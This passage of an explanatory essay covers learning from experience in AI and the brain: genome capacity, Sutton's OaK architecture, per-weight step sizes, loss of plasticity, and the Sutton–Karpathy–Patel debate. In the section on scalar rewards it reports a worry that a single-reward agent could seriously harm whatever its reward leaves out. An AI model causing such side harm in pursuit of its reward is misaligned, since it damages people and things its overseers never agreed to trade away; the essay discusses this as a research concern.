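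Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and others tested the idea on artificial networks in 2024. They trained a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. The larger network did its task well without any learning of its own, even when the genome was several orders of magnitude smaller.

Genes can also lay out much of a real brain without experience. In 2000 Matthijs Verhage and colleagues bred mice whose neurons could not release the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. The brains of the unborn mice still formed normal layers, pathways and synapses, although the neurons later died.

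Six billion bits is also a lot compared with hand-written software, and six times what Turing thought a program would need to play the imitation game. Much of the genome probably does nothing useful, and the rest also contains the instructions for building the liver and the skin. Even if only a tenth matters, that is 75 megabytes, about as much as two million lines of code.

The genome's limited capacity does rule out innate knowledge that is both detailed and arbitrary, such as the vocabulary of English. Chance may determine part of what the genome leaves open about the synapses. If experience has to set all of them, it must supply a great deal of information. Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses and live for about 10⁹ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses for each second of life. Rewards and corrections are far too rare to set that many, so he concluded that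 most learning must come from the senses, without a teacher.

### Rewired ferrets and a single cortical algorithm

The strongest evidence for a general learner in the brain comes from experiments on ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. In 2000 the group reported that cells in the auditory cortex of these animals responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex normally do.

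Sur and two colleagues also tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired one side of the brain and taught the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light on their normal side. Then they showed a light that only the rewired side could process, and the ferrets went to the spout for light. After the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex on that side, the animals no longer responded to that light.

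These results fit a proposal that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle published in 1978. He noted that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, looks much the same everywhere, and suggested that every part performs the same basic operation on different inputs. The modern hypothesis is that the cortex uses one learning algorithm for sight, hearing, movement and language. Studies showing that blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille also support it.

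If the hypothesis is right, it gives the single-method claim a working example. But the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and their brains' map of line angles was less orderly, so the tissue was not fully interchangeable. Sight and hearing are also similar in many ways, and the experiment did not test whether the same tissue could learn language. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argue that the cortex may combine many different kinds of computation, even though it looks uniform.

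The brain probably uses several learning methods. Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that the cortex learns from unlabelled input, the basal ganglia from reward, and the cerebellum from error signals.

### Learning from scratch without a blank slate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, combines a general learner with substantial innate machinery in his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He thinks that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that these parts produce nothing useful at first and become useful only by learning within a lifetime. The genome supplies their learning algorithms and their large-scale layout.

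The remaining parts, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contain innate reactions and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and steer the learning by supplying rewards. Byrnes attributes a newborn's tendency to turn towards faces, for example, to a crude detector in the brainstem rather than to innate knowledge in the cortex. The detector ensures that the cortex gets plenty of faces to learn from.

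His view is often confused with the idea of a blank slate:

| View | Complex innate learning algorithm | Innate drives and reactions | Innate knowledge in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank slate | no | few or none | no |
| Learning from scratch (Byrnes) | yes | yes | no |
| Start-up knowledge in the cortex | yes | yes | yes |

AlphaGo Zero, with its random starting weights and built-in tree search, also learnt from scratch without being a blank slate.

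Byrnes's position is hard to test, because a skill present at birth need not be innate. Before a mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina, and the visual system can learn from them. The genes would then have supplied something like synthetic training data, rather than knowledge or a blank slate. Zador could accept much of this account, though he expects more of the useful wiring to be in place before learning starts.

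### How to count evolution

If evolution counts as training, infants are much less efficient learners than they seem, because their training data includes the lives of all their ancestors. Zador describes evolution and learning as nested processes, one working over generations and the other within a lifetime, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared pretraining to a crude version of evolution. But ancestors pass on very little of what happened to them. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits, over 450 times the capacity of the human genome. A child could inherit a heavily compressed network, but nothing close to a full set of trained weights.

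Byrnes instead likens the genome to the source code of a learning program, a lifetime to a training run, and evolution to an automated search for better code. This makes evolution closer to engineering, since it produces the design of a learner. Unlike Turing's experimenter, though, evolution has no goal and cannot trace a fault to its cause.

A newborn is not an example of a learner with little built-in structure, because everything in the genome is there before the child learns anything. This is true whether evolution is better compared to a search or to a designer.

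The choice does matter for the light-engineering claim, because someone has to find a comparable design. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries had performed about 10⁴¹ operations, about 10¹⁷ times as many as it took to train Chinchilla. People should need far fewer, since they can aim directly at intelligence and copy ideas from the brain. If one algorithm does run most of the cortex, the program might even be short, and nearly all the work would be in discovering it.

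## Agents that learn only from their own experience: Sutton's OaK

Rich Sutton is trying to design a general learner, which he calls OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An OaK agent would start with no knowledge of its surroundings, learn only from what happens when it acts, and never stop learning. OaK is probably the strictest form of the learning approach that anyone is now pursuing. Researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly on small problems, but nobody has shown the whole design working.

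### One reward for everything

Sutton had already argued, with David Silver of the AlphaGo Zero project and two other researchers, that an agent needs only one objective, not a separate goal for each ability. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for the winter and mislead thieves.

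The paper claims that abilities such as perception and planning exist because they help an animal or machine to gain reward. It also conjectures that AGI could be built by putting a good enough trial-and-error learner in a rich environment, where it would acquire these abilities. AlphaZero gives the conjecture limited support, since a reward for winning was enough for it to learn openings, tactics and endgames. But the paper says little about the learner, and accepts that it may need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Choosing reward as the objective leaves most of the work still to do, since AIXI has the same objective and no computer can run it.

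Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that the paper repeats it instead of offering evidence. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, because one can describe almost any behaviour afterwards as maximising something. Silver and colleagues try to rule out that reading. They claim that many different simple rewards would each produce much the same abilities, without a reward designed to produce one ability, such as a point for each correctly named object. Researchers could test this claim, but not yet in an environment as complicated as a squirrel's wood.

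In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) object to combining everything an agent cares about into a single reward. Suppose one wood offers the squirrel 8 units of food and 3 of danger, while another offers 5 of food and no danger. Food minus danger is 5 in both. If a hawk arrives and danger counts double, an agent that kept separate totals can immediately work out that the second wood is better, by 5 to 2. An agent that stored only the combined score has to learn this from new experience. They also worry that an agent with a single reward might do serious harm to whatever the reward leaves out. These are good reasons to keep several rewards, but they don't show that one reward could never produce intelligence.

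The 2021 paper concedes that agents sometimes need knowledge before they can learn it from experience. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions.

### The era of experience

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a forecast in their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, the essay predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, which will far outpace the human data that current systems use.

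The essay predicts four changes. Agents would learn in one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of in short, separate conversations. They would act through instruments and software as well as through text. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, and they would plan by predicting the effects of their actions instead of imitating human reasoning. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. If its reward came from a doctor's judgment of its advice, it could never learn that advice the doctor considered wrong actually worked.

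Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and generated another 100 million by trial and error. But it also started from a pretrained language model, and a proof checker reliably verified whether each proof was correct. By contrast, a health assistant would have to wait weeks for results, which might have many causes other than its advice.

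### From features to plans

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton's summary of a talk he gave that August, lists three special features of the architecture. Every part of the agent learns continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions through a five-step process.

Suppose that an OaK agent controls a robot in a flat, with a reward for each piece of litter it picks up and a small cost for each move:

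1. **Feature.** The agent combines its sensor readings into new signals. One of them happens to be high whenever the robot is in a doorway.
2. **Subtask.** The agent sets itself the task of making that signal high.
3. **Option.** An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. By trial and error, the robot learns to reach the doorway from anywhere in the room and stop there.
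4. **Model.** The agent learns to predict where the option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. **Plan.** The agent uses these predictions to compare sequences of options before it moves.

Options make planning much easier. If the litter is ten moves away and each move can go in four directions, the robot has over a million sequences of moves to consider. If it has five options and needs two of them in a row, it has only 25 sequences of options to consider.

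The subtasks must not make the robot forget its real purpose. In 2023 Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed giving each one this objective:

subtask score = reward on the way + estimated value of the stopping place + bonus × feature

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each move and 10 for driving through a puddle. The short route to the doorway takes four moves and goes through a puddle, so it loses 14 points. The dry route takes seven moves and loses only 7, so the robot learns the dry route. If its subtask were just to reach the doorway as fast as possible, it would learn to drive through the puddle. In small grid worlds, options learnt with the new objective were more useful for planning than options that took the shortest path. But the researchers chose the features themselves, so these tests did not cover the first step.

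In the full design, the agent would keep the features whose options prove useful in plans and replace the others. If this worked without limit, it would answer Minsky's complaint that baby machines fail to invent good new representations. Drescher's program, by comparison, could form only on-off concepts.

Jake Beck, a researcher, told the podcast TalkRL it was odd that Sutton warned against building in structure and then described so much of it. Sutton's defenders can reply, as they do about tree search, that OaK's structure concerns how to learn and contains no knowledge of particular things in the world, such as doorways or litter. But OaK still assumes that useful abstractions take the form of features and options. If they often take some other form, the agent has no way to discover that.

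### A step size for every weight

Ordinary gradient descent multiplies every weight's correction by the same step size. A large step size lets noise keep disturbing weights that were already right, while a small one makes weights that need to follow a changing world lag behind.

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, offered a method called IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), which learns a separate step size for each weight. It applies to a learner whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. Let δ be the target minus the prediction. For each input xᵢ with weight wᵢ and step size αᵢ, the method makes three changes in order:

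- ln αᵢ ← ln αᵢ + θ · δ · xᵢ · hᵢ
- wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ
- hᵢ ← hᵢ · (1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ

Here θ is a small constant that people choose, and hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the bracket in the last line is negative, the method replaces it with zero. The step size grows when a new correction points the same way as the recent ones, because the earlier steps were probably too small, and shrinks when it points the other way, because the weight has probably overshot.

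Take a weight with a step size of 0.1, a record h of 0.5, an input of 1 and θ = 0.1:

| Error δ | Change in ln α | New step size | Change in weight | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.1 | 0.111 | +0.221 | 0.666 |
| −2 | −0.1 | 0.090 | −0.181 | 0.274 |

A single update changes the step size by only about 10%, but these changes add up over thousands of examples.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, two popular methods that also adjust each weight's step size. The task had 20 inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights were always zero, and the other five were +1 or −1, with one of the five changing sign every 20 examples. A good learner should use tiny steps for the fifteen and large steps for the five. IDBD did about as well as a learner that had been told which weights were always zero. Adam and RMSProp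 did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one well-chosen step size.

Adam and RMSProp failed because they divide each correction by its typical size. All 20 inputs varied by the same amount, so every weight got about the same step size. In another test, the learner had to follow a single drifting number through noise. If the noise has a typical size of 1, the best step size is about 0.10 when the number drifts by about 0.1 per step, and 0.62 when it drifts by about 1. Faster drift needs a larger step size, but it also causes larger errors, and RMSProp takes smaller steps when errors are larger.

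These problems were designed to show the difference, and the learner had only one layer. In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed described NetworkIDBD, a version for deeper networks. In their own tests, it learnt the real pattern in a noisy stream of data, while standard gradient descent fitted the noise, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

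### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that keeps learning faces two separate problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new destroys what the network knew before. The other is loss of plasticity, where the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, a network learnt to distinguish two kinds of thing using 600 photographs of each, then repeated the task with thousands of other pairs, one after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The later pairs were no harder, so the training itself had damaged the network. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learnt to walk while the ground's friction kept changing.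 It improved at first and then became much worse.

A new network's random weights give it a wide variety of hidden units to build on. Long training uses up this variety. Some units stop responding to anything, others end up doing nearly the same job, and the weights grow so large that ordinary corrections hardly affect them.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding variety to the network. It rates each hidden unit by its activity multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Occasionally it replaces one of the lowest-rated units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't immediately change the network's answers, and the method won't replace it until it has had time to become useful. In a layer of 500 units, a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step means one new unit every 20 steps. With this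 change, the network kept learning new pairs well through thousands of tasks, and the robot also did much better.

Simpler remedies also help. In the same experiments, penalising large weights prevented much of the decline. Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that such a penalty works very well combined with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals in each layer at a steady scale. So loss of plasticity is probably a manageable engineering problem, and solving it may not require Sutton's method.

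Another obstacle is that deep reinforcement learning usually stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly in batches. Learners that use each observation once and then discard it, as Sutton wants, often become unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* (2024) introduced methods that keep such learners stable on Atari games and simulated robots.

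None of these results shows that a network can learn one thing after another for years and remember it all. The network that did well on its 2,000th pair of pictures might have forgotten the first. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His cure is to give most weights tiny step sizes, so that new examples change only the right parts of the network, and to keep adding new units. But he still hopes to combine these well in the next couple of years.

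| Part of OaK | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A learnt step size for each weight | Works in single-layer learners; early results for deeper networks |
| Staying able to learn | Works on sequences of image tasks and simulated robots |
| Keeping old knowledge while learning | Proposed |
| Options and models for planning | Work in small grid worlds with chosen features |
| Inventing useful features without limit | Proposed |
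| All the parts together | Proposed |

MuZero learnt a model and then planned with it, although Sutton says in the interview that nobody in the field has done this. Javed more accurately says that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. MuZero is not a counterexample to that claim, because it predicts one move at a time.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but thinks that using language skilfully makes up only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn to predict what a person would say, while animals learn to predict what will happen. A model that imitates text has no goal in the world, he said, so nothing that happens can show that its output was wrong. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner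 Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he added that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries.

This describes pretraining well. It is less true of later training on checked answers, as with R1-Zero, though people still have to set up that training.

Javed also argues that language models stop learning once people start using them. A model can use what a user tells it, and a harness can keep notes, but the model's weights stay the same. He contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet. Their brains have revised something that had been true for decades. He acknowledges that the programming tool Cursor updates some of its models after release by pooling data from many users, but one user can't teach such a model something specific.

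This rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents, so everything an agent knows is a rough approximation, and the agent should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. This is a strong argument for learning on the job, which Patel also thinks AGI requires, but it is much less helpful for deciding how the learner should start.

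Sutton thinks that school is a misleading model of learning. No animal receives examples of the right way to move its muscles, and even a pupil who is told that the capital of France is Paris has to work out alone how to pronounce the word. The interviewer objected that squirrels learn without school but can't prove theorems. Sutton answered that language and culture give people big advantages, but that people differ from animals only in degree.

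### What Karpathy and Patel replied

Andrej Karpathy answered in October 2025 that animals are a poor example of learning from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so of birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error. In his view, much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation, or fine adjustment of what evolution had already built. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining as a crude but practical substitute. He accepted that this produces a different kind of mind from an animal's, and compared language models to ghosts because they are distilled from what people have written.

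Sutton's own 2021 paper made nearly the same point, using a gazelle as its example. The point is a serious objection to starting an agent with nothing. But a genome holds so little information that evolution's head start must consist mostly of a good design and some well-chosen instincts, whereas pretraining supplies a huge amount of knowledge. The zebra example shows that a learner benefits from a head start, but not which kind is better.

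Patel replied in October 2025 that imitation and learning from experience are complementary. For example, AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from human games. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but which civilisation needed before it could build solar panels. A language model could likewise be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. He suggested letting a model choose when to train itself on new material, and using reinforcement learning to reward it for teaching itself well.

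Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had tried something similar a few months earlier. Their model, SEAL, wrote its own notes on a passage and then trained on them, and reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. It answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. The model had learnt to teach itself, but it forgot earlier passages as it learnt new ones, which is the problem that Sutton wants to solve.

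The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Javed tells Sequoia Capital that companies can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and expects people to copy trained agents instead of starting each one from nothing. The remaining disagreement is partly technical. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from the beginning to use the new methods, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Patel's route would let them keep their existing models.

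### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. They plan to start with a handful of people who already share their ideas. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The results that support the plan come from earlier academic work, except for the NetworkIDBD tests.

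Javed admits that the goal is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He hopes it will be possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, they will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Nobody has built the 2,000-watt agent, and at that rate computers would improve only tenfold in five years.

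Silver's company is much larger. He left Google DeepMind in late 2025 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Sequoia and Lightspeed. Silver also calls human data a fossil fuel, but he concludes that the company should do without it. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.

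*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that the company had hired six senior people and called them cofounders. One of them is Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the learning rule that DeepMind's agents discovered automatically. News about Ineffable has so far been mostly about its money, computers and staff, so investors are relying largely on what Silver achieved with games.

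Silver plans to train his "superlearners" in simulated environments, and Sutton and Javed think this is a mistake if people write the simulations. Javed points out that self-driving car companies, which train in simulation, need large teams of engineers to build the simulator and correct it whenever they find that it differs from real roads. He would have the agent learn its own simulator from experience, so it could correct the errors itself. Silver's approach has the better record, thanks to AlphaGo Zero, but Ineffable will need simulations of things far harder to describe than the rules of Go.
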